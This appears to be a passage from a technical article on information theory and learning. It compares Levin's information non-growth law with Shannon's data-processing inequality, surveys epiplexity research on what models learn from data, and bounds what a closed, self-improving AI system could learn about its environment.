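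Epstein sees a conflict between the postulate and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. In his thought experiment, an apparatus measures the spins of m electrons, each equally likely to be up or down. In one of the 2^m branches, the results match the first m binary digits of the halting probability. Directions to the laboratory take only on the order of log m bits, so the people in that branch have a leak of nearly m bits. In a single world, physicists can disregard an event with a probability of 2^(−m), as they disregard the chance that a broken vase will reassemble itself. Epstein argues that believers in many worlds cannot do this, because for them the branch certainly exists.

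The same reasoning would count against the second law, though, since broken vases reassemble themselves in some branches too. The result also depends on whether the directions must name the branch as well as the laboratory. If they must, the postulate holds, because picking out one branch among 2^m takes m bits. Epstein suggests that the simplest solution is to accept that the postulate fails in some branches.

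Epstein finds a second conflict with constructor theory, in which David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto try to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible. A transformation is possible unless a law of physics forbids a device from performing it reliably and to any desired accuracy. No familiar law forbids a device that turns a row of m zeros into the first m digits of the halting probability, but the postulate implies that nobody could find such a device by following short directions. When asked whether constructor theory would incorporate the halting problem, Deutsch replied that such issues arise only for infinite sets. Epstein objects that, under the postulate, they also arise for finite strings.

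The conflict is weaker if "possible" means only that some device would perform the transformation. Such a device could have the digits built in, like a program that contains its target. The transformation would still count as possible, although the postulate would limit how easily anyone could find or build the device.

### What counts as physically obtainable

Porter also asks which sequences are physically obtainable. One answer is "only the computable ones", but that excludes the results of endless coin tossing. Anyone who rejects this answer needs a reason to exclude uncomputable sequences that arise as limits of computations, such as the halting sequence, since a physical machine could in principle carry out those computations.

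Porter discusses the postulate for infinite sequences, where it means that I(X:Y) is finite. Levin's version with lengths allows a partial reply. Suppose a machine keeps revising a table of which programs of up to 1,000 bits halt. Stating a time at which the table is correct takes nearly 1,000 bits, and these bits count towards k. The instruction "read the table once it has stopped changing" is much shorter, but nobody could follow it, because nothing shows when the table has changed for the last time. The postulate therefore assumes, without stating it, that someone can carry out the instructions without already having information about the target. An internet address meets this condition, but Levin doesn't give a general definition of it.

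The meaning of "mathematically defined" is less of a problem. Porter points out that the argument about arithmetic still works if the postulate covers only sequences that are limits of computations, because the number that serves as Levin's password is such a limit.

Porter's remaining question is why we should use Levin's definition of mutual information. For infinite sequences, a good reason is that Levin's formula is the smallest extension of the finite measure that obeys the non-growth law, so a completion of PA that carries infinite information under it does so under every other such extension. The choice of the finite measure is more open to dispute, since some completions carry almost no information about the password under the alternative measure K(y) − K(y|x). Porter thinks Levin's argument is significant for its mathematics, which led to the general study of deep tasks.

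The John Templeton Foundation describes a research project that considers three attitudes to the postulate: accepting it outright, accepting it provisionally as a stance that mathematicians take in practice, or rejecting it. Provisional acceptance fits the evidence best. Nobody has demonstrated a leak, but a leak would be so hard to recognize that the lack of known cases is weak support for the postulate.

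### Targets that the postulate does not cover

The postulate does not apply to physical targets, such as a stranger's password or the melting point of a metal. Two physical sequences can share any number of bits, as a photograph and its negative do. The non-growth law still limits what a closed system can learn about physical targets, but the postulate does not limit how much information about them an instrument can bring in.

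The postulate covers computable targets but does not restrict access to them. It allows a book to contain a million digits of π because a short program can print them, so the book and the digits share little information. Levin wrote in 1980 that a computable sequence is, in this sense, independent even of itself.

The postulate also allows short targets, since two sequences cannot share more bits than the simpler one contains. The answer to a single yes-or-no question is one bit, which is always within the limit of k + n + c. The postulate therefore allows mathematicians to settle the Riemann hypothesis, or any other particular question, by insight into new axioms. It excludes only a process that would settle all such questions.

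## How the law compares with Shannon's data-processing inequality

Claude Shannon's data-processing inequality, from the theory of communication he founded in 1948, is an older and better-known counterpart to Levin's law. It also implies that processing cannot add information, and machine learning researchers often cite it. But the two results measure information differently, so they apply to different questions.

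### Shannon's measure of information

Shannon's theory deals with random variables, which are quantities that take each of their possible values with a certain probability. The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x),

where the sum runs over all values x. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the entropy is only about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to predict.

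The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after someone learns Y. The mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The last expression has the same form as Levin's definition, with entropy in place of complexity. A semicolon marks Shannon's measure and a colon marks the algorithmic one.

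Shannon's mutual information is never negative, but Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a single observation can leave us less certain than before. Suppose a machine has a warning light that comes on one day in ten. The machine always works when the light is off and fails half the time when the light is on. Before we look at the light, our uncertainty about whether the machine will work is 0.29 bits. If the light is on, our uncertainty rises to 1 bit, so seeing it on provides −0.71 bits of information. The mutual information is the average over all days, which is 0.19 bits.

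### The inequality and its proof

Let W, X and Y be random variables that form a chain, W → X → Y. This means that Y depends on W only through X, so that once we know X, learning W does not change the probabilities of Y. For example, W could be a fact, X a measurement of it, and Y whatever a computer calculates from the measurement, with or without random numbers of its own. The data-processing inequality states that

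I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

To prove it, we count the information that X and Y together give about W in two ways, by learning X first or by learning Y first:

I(W;(X,Y)) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y).

Here I(W;Y|X) is the additional information that Y gives about W to someone who already knows X. In a chain, this is zero. Therefore

I(W;Y) = I(W;X) − I(W;X|Y),

and the last term, which is the information that the processing has lost, cannot be negative. Sometimes nothing is lost. Gács and colleagues give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where the number of heads in n tosses carries as much information about the bias as the full record of the tosses.

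For example, let W be a fair coin toss that someone sends as one bit through a channel that flips it 10 percent of the time. The receiver's remaining uncertainty about W is 0.47 bits, so the received bit X carries 0.53 bits of information about W. Suppose a second channel of the same kind passes X on as Y. Then Y differs from W if exactly one of the channels flips the bit, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The remaining uncertainty is now 0.68 bits, so Y carries only 0.32 bits about W. After ten such channels, the output would carry less than 0.01 bits about W.

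A second reading of W itself has the opposite effect. If the receiver gets W through two separate channels, the two received bits together carry 0.74 bits of information about W, because each depends directly on W.

### What the weights of a model can hold

The inequality also applies to machine learning. Let W be some fact about the world, D the training data, B the initial design of the system, and E any other input, such as people's ratings of its answers. Training turns these into the weights V, the numbers that determine how the trained model behaves. If the random numbers used in training are independent of everything else, then

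I(W;V) ≤ I(W;(D,B,E)).

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* gives this bound for a learner with data and background information. We have to measure the inputs jointly because of cases like the one-time pad.

The bound fails if we leave out an input. Suppose developers train ten models on the same data and keep the one that does best on fresh examples. Their choice depends on those examples, so the weights they keep may carry information about W that D and B lack. This choice can add at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3.

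The weights also can't carry more information than their own entropy. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models actually store. The models were trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (the parameters are the numbers that make up the weights). A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 increased the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

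### Averages and individual objects

Shannon's inequality applies to averages, so it allows exceptions in individual runs. In the example, both channels flip the bit in one run out of a hundred, and the second error corrects the first, so Y is right although X was wrong. Levin's law applies to a particular target and a particular set of data, and it limits the probability of gaining information by luck.

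Shannon's theory also requires a joint probability distribution, which states how likely each combination of values is. Kolmogorov wrote, in a passage that Grünwald and Vitányi quote, that probabilities suit a stream of congratulatory telegrams. But he did not see how to apply them to the information in a novel, or in a novel's translation relative to the original. If a source sends one of two novels, its entropy is at most 1 bit, however complex the novels are.

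Morris and colleagues had the same difficulty with language models. They wanted to know how much of one dataset one trained model had memorized, and a single case does not determine any probabilities. They therefore used Kolmogorov complexity to define memorization as the number of bits the model saves in describing the data. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they estimated it from the probabilities the model assigns to the data. A text with probability p takes about log(1/p) bits to describe.

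Levin's law needs its additive constant to allow for programs that already contain the target, whereas Shannon's inequality is exact because its target varies. A fixed program with a password built in is right only when W happens to be that password. If the programmer knows W and writes the program to match, the program varies with W, and we have to count it as part of X.

### Agreement on average

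If a program can compute the joint distribution f of X and Y, the average algorithmic information between their values is close to Shannon's mutual information. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes f. Gács and colleagues prove that, up to additive constants,

I(X;Y) − K(f) ≤ Σ f(x,y) I(x:y) ≤ I(X;Y) + 2K(f).

The proof compares complexity with entropy. A program that contains f can give each value x a codeword of about log 1/f(x) bits, so the average complexity of the values exceeds the entropy by at most about K(f). The average cannot be less than the entropy, because no self-delimiting code has a shorter average length. Mutual information is the sum of two such quantities minus a third, so using complexity in place of entropy can make it too high by about 2K(f) or too low by about K(f), which gives the two bounds. If the machine is given f, the error is at most a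 constant.

For example, suppose someone sends a thousand fair coin tosses through the channel with 10 percent errors. The sent and received strings have a Shannon mutual information of 531 bits. A short program can compute the probabilities, so the algorithmic information between the two strings is also about 531 bits on average.

The two measures can differ greatly if f is complex. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) describes a distribution that puts all its probability on a single pair of identical strings. Since nothing about the pair is uncertain, its Shannon information is zero. But if the string is a million random bits, the algorithmic information is about a million bits. This does not contradict the theorem, because any program that computes f must contain the string, so K(f) is also about a million bits.

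### Targets with no uncertainty

The halting sequence is another target with no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, because it has only one possible value. Its entropy is therefore zero, and so is its mutual information with anything else. Shannon's inequality then reduces to 0 ≤ 0, which even a box that printed the halting sequence would satisfy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that objects that are not random contain no information in Shannon's theory. Levin's law does apply to the halting sequence, because the sequence has unlimited complexity.

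A mathematician can reduce her uncertainty by computation alone. Suppose she gives each of a thousand programs an even chance of halting, independently of the others. She runs them all for an hour, and 300 of them halt. Her uncertainty has fallen by at least 300 bits, although the computer received nothing except the programs. This does not violate Shannon's inequality, because her beliefs were not consistent probabilities. Consistent probabilities would have given a probability of 1 to anything that followed from what she already knew, including what the programs do in their first hour. Under Levin's law, the 300 results add almost no information to the list of programs, since a short program can reproduce them from the list.

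Even when the target is chosen at random, Shannon's inequality does not rule out some impossible computations. If someone picks a program at random and asks whether it halts, the answer is uncertain, but the program's text determines it. Shannon's theory therefore treats the text as containing the complete answer. The inequality would allow a machine to extract that answer from the text of every program, but Turing proved that no machine can do this.

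### When Shannon's version is the better tool

For most practical questions about a learning system, Shannon's inequality is more useful than Levin's law. Engineers often know how a sensor makes errors, or can estimate this from many readings, so they can calculate how much information the sensor provides. They also usually want a system to work well across many users or environments, so they need an average.

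Shannon's measure also works for small amounts of information. If a sensor misreads one bit in ten, a single reading provides at most 0.53 bits, and a thousand readings provide at most 531. Levin's bound has an additive constant, which would make the bound useless for a single reading but would matter less for a thousand.

The drawback of Shannon's inequality is that the amount of information depends on the distribution we choose. If we assume from the start that W almost certainly has a particular value, its entropy is close to zero and no data can provide much information about it. This is harmless if the distribution reflects observed frequencies, but more of a problem for a target that exists only once, about which people may reasonably disagree. Levin's law avoids this choice, but its quantities can't be computed.

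### Limits on information are not limits on accuracy or skill

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, show that cleaning up a noisy photograph can't help an ideal classifier recognize what it shows, as the data-processing inequality implies. An ideal classifier knows the exact probability of each label given the image. Real classifiers have to learn from a limited number of examples, and processing can help them by making the information in an image easier to use.

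Turgeman and Tirer prove this for a simple case in which the data form two overlapping clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. The classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. The processing removes some of the dimensions but preserves the distance between the true centres. If there are equal numbers of examples from both clouds, the processing reduces the error for any finite number of examples. This result relies on a formula for the error that is accurate in high dimensions. In one of their settings, the processing reduces the number of dimensions from 2,000 to 1,000, and the classifier has 10,000 examples. Their formula gives an error rate of about 26.0 percent without the processing and 24.5 percent with it. An ideal classifier would have an error rate of 22.7 percent.

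They also tested the idea on a standard set of small photographs with added noise. A neural network trained to classify the photographs made fewer errors when they removed the noise first. However, they had trained the noise-removing program on 15,000 clean images that the classifier never received. The cleaned photograph carries no more information about its label than the noisy one, but the system as a whole had received additional input. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from processing alone.

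Another mistake is to treat the inequality as a limit on skill. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at board games by playing against itself. Like the self-taught chess program described earlier, it needed computation, not information. Both Shannon's theory and the algorithmic theory seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, so Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of information that accounts for limited computing power. Treating the inequality as a limit on skill can also make retraining a model on its own output seem useless in every case.

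The inequality also does not show which learning method is best, since methods with the same limit can extract very different amounts of information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* illustrates this with a row of zeros with a single 1, which is equally likely to be in any position. If the row has 1,024 positions, it contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A learner with time to inspect only half of the positions obtains 5.5 of those bits on average.

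## What computation can add when information cannot grow

Many websites protect their traffic with a public key that contains the product N of two secret prime numbers, p and q. N determines both primes, so a very short program can find them by trying every possible divisor. In Levin's sense, N already carries all the information about p and q, and factoring it adds none. But if N has 2,048 bits, a common size, the program may have to try about 10^308 divisors. Better methods exist, but no known method could factor such a key on existing computers. (Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, and a large enough quantum computer could run one.)

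A pseudorandom generator shows the same gap between what data determine and what an observer can work out. This program stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's complexity is at most about 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2^256 seeds until one reproduced the beginning of the string, and then predict the rest, but a fast observer cannot predict any of it noticeably better than chance. Such generators exist if one-way functions do, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

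Levin concedes in *Forbidden Information* that "Kolmogorov information is not the only desirable commodity." Someone who wants to read a message encrypted with N needs the prime factors of N, not just data that determine them. To measure what they gain by computing, we have to account for computation time.

### Program length plus the logarithm of running time

The simplest way is to set a time limit. The time-bounded complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. This complexity falls towards K(x) as t grows. A few lines of code can print p from N given unlimited time, but the shortest known programs that do so within a trillion steps contain many of the digits of p.

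Levin's measure Kt avoids having to choose a limit by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |r| + log t(r),

where r is any program that prints x, |r| is its length in bits, and t(r) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one more bit of code. This is a natural exchange rate, because a program that lacks one bit can try both values in twice the time. Kt(x|y) is the same measure for programs that receive y as input.

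Kt is the basis of Levin search, the general method mentioned earlier for problems whose answers a program can check. The search runs all programs side by side and gives each l-bit program a fraction 2^(−l) of the computer's time. These fractions add up to at most 1 because the programs are self-delimiting. Whenever a program prints a candidate, the search checks it. If an l-bit program can find and check the answer in t steps, the search succeeds after about 2^l · t steps. The logarithm of this number is l + log t, so the search takes about 2^Kt steps, where Kt is that of the answer given the problem.

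Levin's search takes at most about 2^l times as long as the best possible factoring program, where l is that program's length in bits, even if nobody has thought of the program. For a 1,000-bit program, that factor is about 10^301, so the search is useless in practice unless the program is very short.

Kt also limits what a closed system can work out in a given time. If its code has 10,000 bits and it derives x from its data y in t steps, then Kt(x|y) is at most about 10,000 + log t. Doubling the running time raises this bound by only one bit. An answer with a Kt of 10,200 given y would take this system at least 2^200 steps, or about 10^60.

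### Logical depth

Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988, is the number of steps needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest possible. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are shallow too, because their shortest description is little more than a copy of them. But the list of all 100-bit programs that halt is extremely deep, because no physical computer could work it out from its 100-bit description. The complete table of best chess moves is probably deep as well. A deep object can save its owner a lot of computing, even if it carries little information.

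Neither Kt nor logical depth explains why the pseudorandom string looks random. Both measure how hard an object is to produce, and someone who has the seed can produce the million bits quickly, so the string is shallow and has a small Kt. For an observer who has only the finished string, the hard part is finding the seed.

### Usable information

In 2020, Yilun Xu and colleagues defined usable information, which depends on the observer. They start from a family V of predictors, such as all those the observer has the computing power to run. A predictor that gave probability P to what then happened pays log 1/P bits. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average payment that any predictor in V can achieve for the target Y without data, and let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest with the data X. The usable information in X about Y is

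I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information.

Unlike Shannon's measure, usable information can increase when a program processes the data. Let X be the results of two fair coin tosses, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Suppose the observer can read only one digit of its input. Either toss alone leaves Y at even odds, so the observer's uncertainty about Y is 1 bit with or without the data, and the usable information is zero. If a program replaces the two tosses with a single digit, 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, the observer can read that digit and always predict Y correctly. The usable information is then 1 bit. Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit before and after the processing. If the data had contained only one of the tosses, no program could have raised the usable information above zero.

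Encryption has the opposite effect. It can reduce the usable information to almost nothing for anyone without the key, although the encrypted text may still determine the message in principle.

Finzi and colleagues object that this definition limits the time a predictor takes to run but not the time it takes to find that predictor. The best predictor in the family may be one that no realistic amount of training would produce. They also want to measure how much structure a model has learned, whereas usable information depends only on how well the model predicts.

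### How epiplexity separates structure from apparent randomness

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Let X be a random dataset and T a time limit. They consider every program P that can, within the limit, calculate the probability of any possible dataset and generate samples. To describe the data with P, we need |P| bits for the program itself and an average of E[log 1/P(X)] bits for the data. Let P* be the program for which the total is smallest. Then

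S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity and H_T is the time-bounded entropy. A longer program is best only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length it adds. Epiplexity therefore measures the patterns worth storing in a model, and time-bounded entropy measures what the model still cannot predict.

The table compares three sources that each produce a million bits. "Small" means a constant that does not grow with the amount of data.

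| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zeros | 0 | Small | Small |
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | Small |
| Generator with a random 256-bit seed | 256 | Nearly 1,000,000 | Small |

For the generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that n output bits have time-bounded entropy of at least n − 2 − nε and epiplexity of at most nε plus a constant, where ε is the largest advantage a fast program can have in telling the output from coin tosses. Both bounds hold on average over all seeds. For a fixed seed, a program of about 256 bits could contain the seed and reproduce the string, even if no fast observer could have found that program.

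None of the three sources has much structure to learn, and it is hard to prove that any source does. If one-way functions exist, some sources of n bits have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, but log n is only about 20 for a million bits. The proof works by counting possibilities and does not identify a particular source. Evidence for larger epiplexity therefore comes from experiments.

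Since nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to describe the result. The simpler of their two methods uses the training loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode each new piece of data using the model's predictions before it learns from that data. They subtract the final model's loss on the same data and add up the differences. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token (a short piece of text) to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. The estimate is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls almost at once.

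This method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. The more careful method trains a student model on samples that a teacher model generates, and its estimate is the number of bits needed to specify those samples to someone who already has the student. The careful method is usually 2 to 10 times slower. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets in the same order.

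### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain three apparent conflicts between information theory and machine learning. One is that deterministic processing cannot create information, yet models learn from data that a short program generated. Their experiment on this conflict used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models on 100 million tokens to take a random starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

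Three rules of about the same length gave very different results. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, so its epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output they could not distinguish from random data. Under rule 54, patterns form, move and collide, and the models kept improving with more computing power. Rule 54 had by far the highest estimated epiplexity of the three.

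Another conflict concerns the order of data. In both classical theories, two objects contain the same total information whichever comes first (up to a constant in Kolmogorov's theory). But if a file lists two large primes followed by their product, a fast observer can predict the product. If the product comes first, the observer cannot predict the primes, although the product determines them. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version for one-way functions that rearrange the n-bit strings. A fast observer sees more total randomness when the function's output comes before its input, and the difference grows faster than log n.

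Another experiment tested the effect of order with records of chess games. Some models received the moves followed by the final position, while others received the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task was harder, and with enough computing power it gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the final position first were better at judging which side was ahead.

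The remaining conflict is whether a model can learn anything that was absent from the process that generated its data. The author of a murder mystery, for example, can choose the murderer before writing the book, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to infer it from the clues. In one experiment, a program drew random tables of the probabilities that one of eight symbols follows another. It showed models part of each table, then a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the whole table. The models learned to use the visible probabilities and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence, although the generating program never estimated anything. Epiplexity was higher when the table was partly visible than when it was fully visible or fully hidden.

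Another experiment with rule 54 suggests that some of this structure substitutes for computing time. One type of model predicted the final row directly, and another worked through the steps in between. With limited computing power, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity rose as it learned more about how patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model suddenly did better with a much shorter description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the model had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly.

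### Epiplexity has no target

These results are consistent with Levin's law and the data-processing inequality, which limit how much information data can carry about a separate target. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn from the data, whatever that structure concerns. A model trained on rule 54 learns about colliding patterns, but it learns nothing about the weather unless the starting rows depend on it. A rise in epiplexity is therefore not evidence that a closed system has learned about its surroundings.

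*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the name "epiplexity" for two separately defined quantities. The first is the mutual information between an agent's internal state and the hidden features of its environment. The second is the structural part of a description under limited computing power. When researchers have no access to the hidden features, the paper reports only the second. In principle, a simulation unrelated to the environment could give an agent a high value for the second and zero for the first.

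*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives an example from banking. A risk model can learn about market crises from a simulator because it receives only the simulated prices and has to discover the patterns in them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can fall sharply. However realistic the patterns are, any information they carry about actual crises came from whoever wrote the simulator or from its data. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) similarly describes the benefit of deterministic processing as making hidden structure explicit for an observer with limited computing power.

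### Whether high epiplexity makes data useful

Finzi and colleagues suggest that models can reuse learned structure on new tasks. They estimated the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small images with models of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity and the images had the least, although the images contained the most total information. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was apparent randomness, such as the exact values of pixels. The difference in epiplexity could help explain why training on text improves performance on so many other tasks. But text and images differ in many ways, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

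In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested the idea more directly. Two of them had also worked on the original paper. They trained a separate model on each of five kinds of text, including scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity had higher average accuracy on seven other tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but it was calculated from only five data points.

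Su and colleagues then chose training data by predicting which sources would raise epiplexity most. Existing estimates of epiplexity only work on data a model has already seen, so the researchers extrapolated from the loss curves during training. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way answered an average of 43.3 percent of questions correctly across ten tasks, compared with 42.8 percent using an existing selection method and 42.2 percent without selection. For a smaller model, the two selection methods scored almost the same.

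Su and colleagues also used epiplexity as a reward for a model that generated training text for a second model. Both started as copies of GPT-2, an early language model. The second model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an ordinary copy of GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0, and they describe the differences between methods as small compared with the variation between runs. When both models started with random weights, the training made essentially no difference. The improvement therefore depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing.

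Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, shows that a measure of a dataset's total structure can be a poor guide to test performance. Each artificial training example had a long background section followed by a short clue, and the test depended only on the clue. Dataset A had elaborate, regular backgrounds and a useful clue in 10 percent of examples, while dataset B had simpler backgrounds and a useful clue in 95 percent. A score based on how well a small model could compress each dataset ranked A higher in all three runs. On the test, which used altered backgrounds, the model trained on B scored 25 and 47 percentage points higher than the model trained on A in two runs, and less than one point lower in the third.

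Li's score is essentially the lowest loss the model reached on data held back from training. Epiplexity depends instead on how much the model had to learn to reach that loss, so the experiment does not show that epiplexity would rank the datasets wrongly. But the underlying objection applies to epiplexity too, because neither measure reflects which structure a task requires. Epiplexity is also hard to use to guide training directly because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, neither way of estimating it naturally gives a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute to calculate.

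### The limits that remain

An observer's average log loss in predicting Y from X cannot fall below Shannon's conditional entropy H(Y|X), however much computing power the observer has. If the observer already knows the overall probabilities of Y, the usable information in X is therefore at most the mutual information I(X;Y). Processing X can bring the usable information closer to this limit, but by the data-processing inequality it cannot raise the limit.

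For the public key, the limit includes every digit of both primes. For the earlier 20-bit password with an 8-bit hash, it is about 8 bits. If the data are independent of the target, the limit is zero. The same limit applies when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, or when a person reflects on her values. Either may reach new conclusions, but only if the information they started with was enough to support them.

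Time-bounded entropy measures how much a fast observer fails to predict, so it can increase without the observer learning anything. When the generator expands its seed, the time-bounded entropy rises from about 256 bits to nearly a million because the seed is hidden from the observer, even though that short seed still determines the whole output.

A message from outside can also be valuable without adding any information in Levin's sense. If someone tells a closed system the prime p, the system can divide N by p to get the other factor. N already determined both factors, and the system could have found them itself with enough time, so the message adds no information about them, though it saves an enormous amount of computation.

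## What a closed self-improving system can learn about its environment

Suppose a developer installs an AI system on a computer with no network, camera or microphone. Its initial state, s₀, consists of its code, neural network weights and stored data. The system may rewrite all of this, train successors and run as long as it has power. The earlier bound for self-rewriting programs implies that, except by rare luck, its state after N rounds contains at most I(s₀:y) + K(N) + c bits of information about any fact y in its environment. K(N) is small for any practical N, so what the system can learn depends almost entirely on what the developer put in, knowingly or not.

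### What the system can still work out

A large library contains the answers to many questions that nobody has asked. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the recorded motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. A closed system with the same records could have done the calculation, but it could not have confirmed the result without a telescope.

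The system can also compress its library. If it replaces a table of planetary positions with the law of gravitation and a few starting values, it frees memory and can predict positions that are missing from the table. It can plan for several kinds of weather without knowing which it will meet. And it can look for better algorithms, since a proof is enough to show that a faster multiplication method is correct.

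A system could make a lot of progress this way. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that AI researchers wrote some of today's software by applying mathematical reasoning to old datasets, so someone with unlimited computing power could in principle have derived it from what people knew in 1960. Perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, though it is unclear how much of that design is a historical accident. But no amount of computing in 1960 would have revealed what later telescopes recorded, or the unpredictable changes in art, culture and politics since then.

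### A constant that only experiments can reveal

Let y be a physical constant with 2^30 (about a billion) possible values, all equally likely given everything in s₀. Whatever the system computes first, its guess at y has a one in 2^30 chance of being right. The system can simulate a universe for each value and predict the result of every experiment there, but it cannot tell from the results which universe is the real one, because it has to choose the value before it starts each simulation.

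Thirty yes-or-no experiments are enough if each one halves the remaining range, just as 20 questions were enough for the 20-bit password. No plan can guarantee the answer with fewer, because 29 results can form only 2^29 patterns, and each pattern leads to a single answer. After k experiments, the chance of naming the right value is at most 2^(k−30), which is one half for 29 experiments and about one in a thousand for 20. Lu proves that the minimum stays the same even if the learner rewrites its method of choosing questions.

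Thinking helps the system choose its experiments well. If it tested the values one at a time, it would need about 537 million experiments on average. A smaller example of a wasted experiment, adapted from Lu, uses a secret of three binary digits. Each experiment reveals whether a chosen group of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose the system tests the first and second digits, then the first and third, then the second and third. The last result follows from the other two, so it adds nothing, and the secrets 110 and 001 would give the same three results. A system that did the algebra beforehand would replace the third test with a test of the first digit alone, and could then work out the secret from the three results.

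The figure of 30 applies when experiments never err and s₀ contains no clue about the constant. If one result in ten is wrong, each provides at most 0.53 bits, so the system needs at least about 57 experiments. If s₀ contains a theory that narrows the constant to 1,024 values, ten error-free experiments are enough, although the system might need years of computation to work out what the theory implies.

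### Prediction from an information vantage point

Most initial states contain some clues about most facts. To state how much anyone could do with these clues, Ebtekar and colleagues start from the background mentioned earlier, which is everything that a predictor can look up. They call this the "information vantage point" and measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that points to it. Someone with no other source needs the full text of *Hamlet*, someone with internet access needs only a short download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. An AI that works through a computer's command line can access installed software with a short command, but it can't access other people's private files or next year's share prices. An engineer chose this vantage point for the AI by deciding what to connect.

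Let q be the information in the vantage point, and let M_q(x) be the probability that a universal machine prints data beginning with x if it can look things up in q and runs on coin tosses instead of a program. Predicting with M_q is Solomonoff induction from that vantage point. As before, a predictor that gave x a probability P(x) pays log 1/P(x) bits, which is its log loss. Now compare M_q with a rival predictor whose code is p. The information that p adds about x for someone who already has q is

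I(p:x|q) = log M_{p,q}(x) − log M_q(x),

where M_{p,q} can look things up in both p and q. In this notation, the earlier limit on how far a rival can beat Solomonoff induction is

log loss of M_q − log loss of the rival ≤ I(p:x|q) + c.

The constant depends only on the reference machine, and the theorem holds even if an opponent picks the data.

The proof uses the fact that M_{p,q} is a weighted average of the predictions of all programs that can consult p and q. One of those programs runs the rival, so M_{p,q}(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gave to x. Dividing both by M_q(x) and taking logarithms gives the theorem. For example, if the rival gave a record of a thousand bits a probability of 2^(−700) and M_q gave it only 2^(−1000), the rival's code must contain about 300 bits of information about the record that q lacks. The full theorem is stricter because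 it also subtracts the information q adds about the record once p is known.

Ebtekar and colleagues' earlier bound on the information in a program's output, "No information ex nihilo", limits how such a rival could arise. If a program r uses q and random bits to write the rival's code p, the average of I(p:x|q) is at most the smaller of r's length and I(r:x|q), plus a constant.

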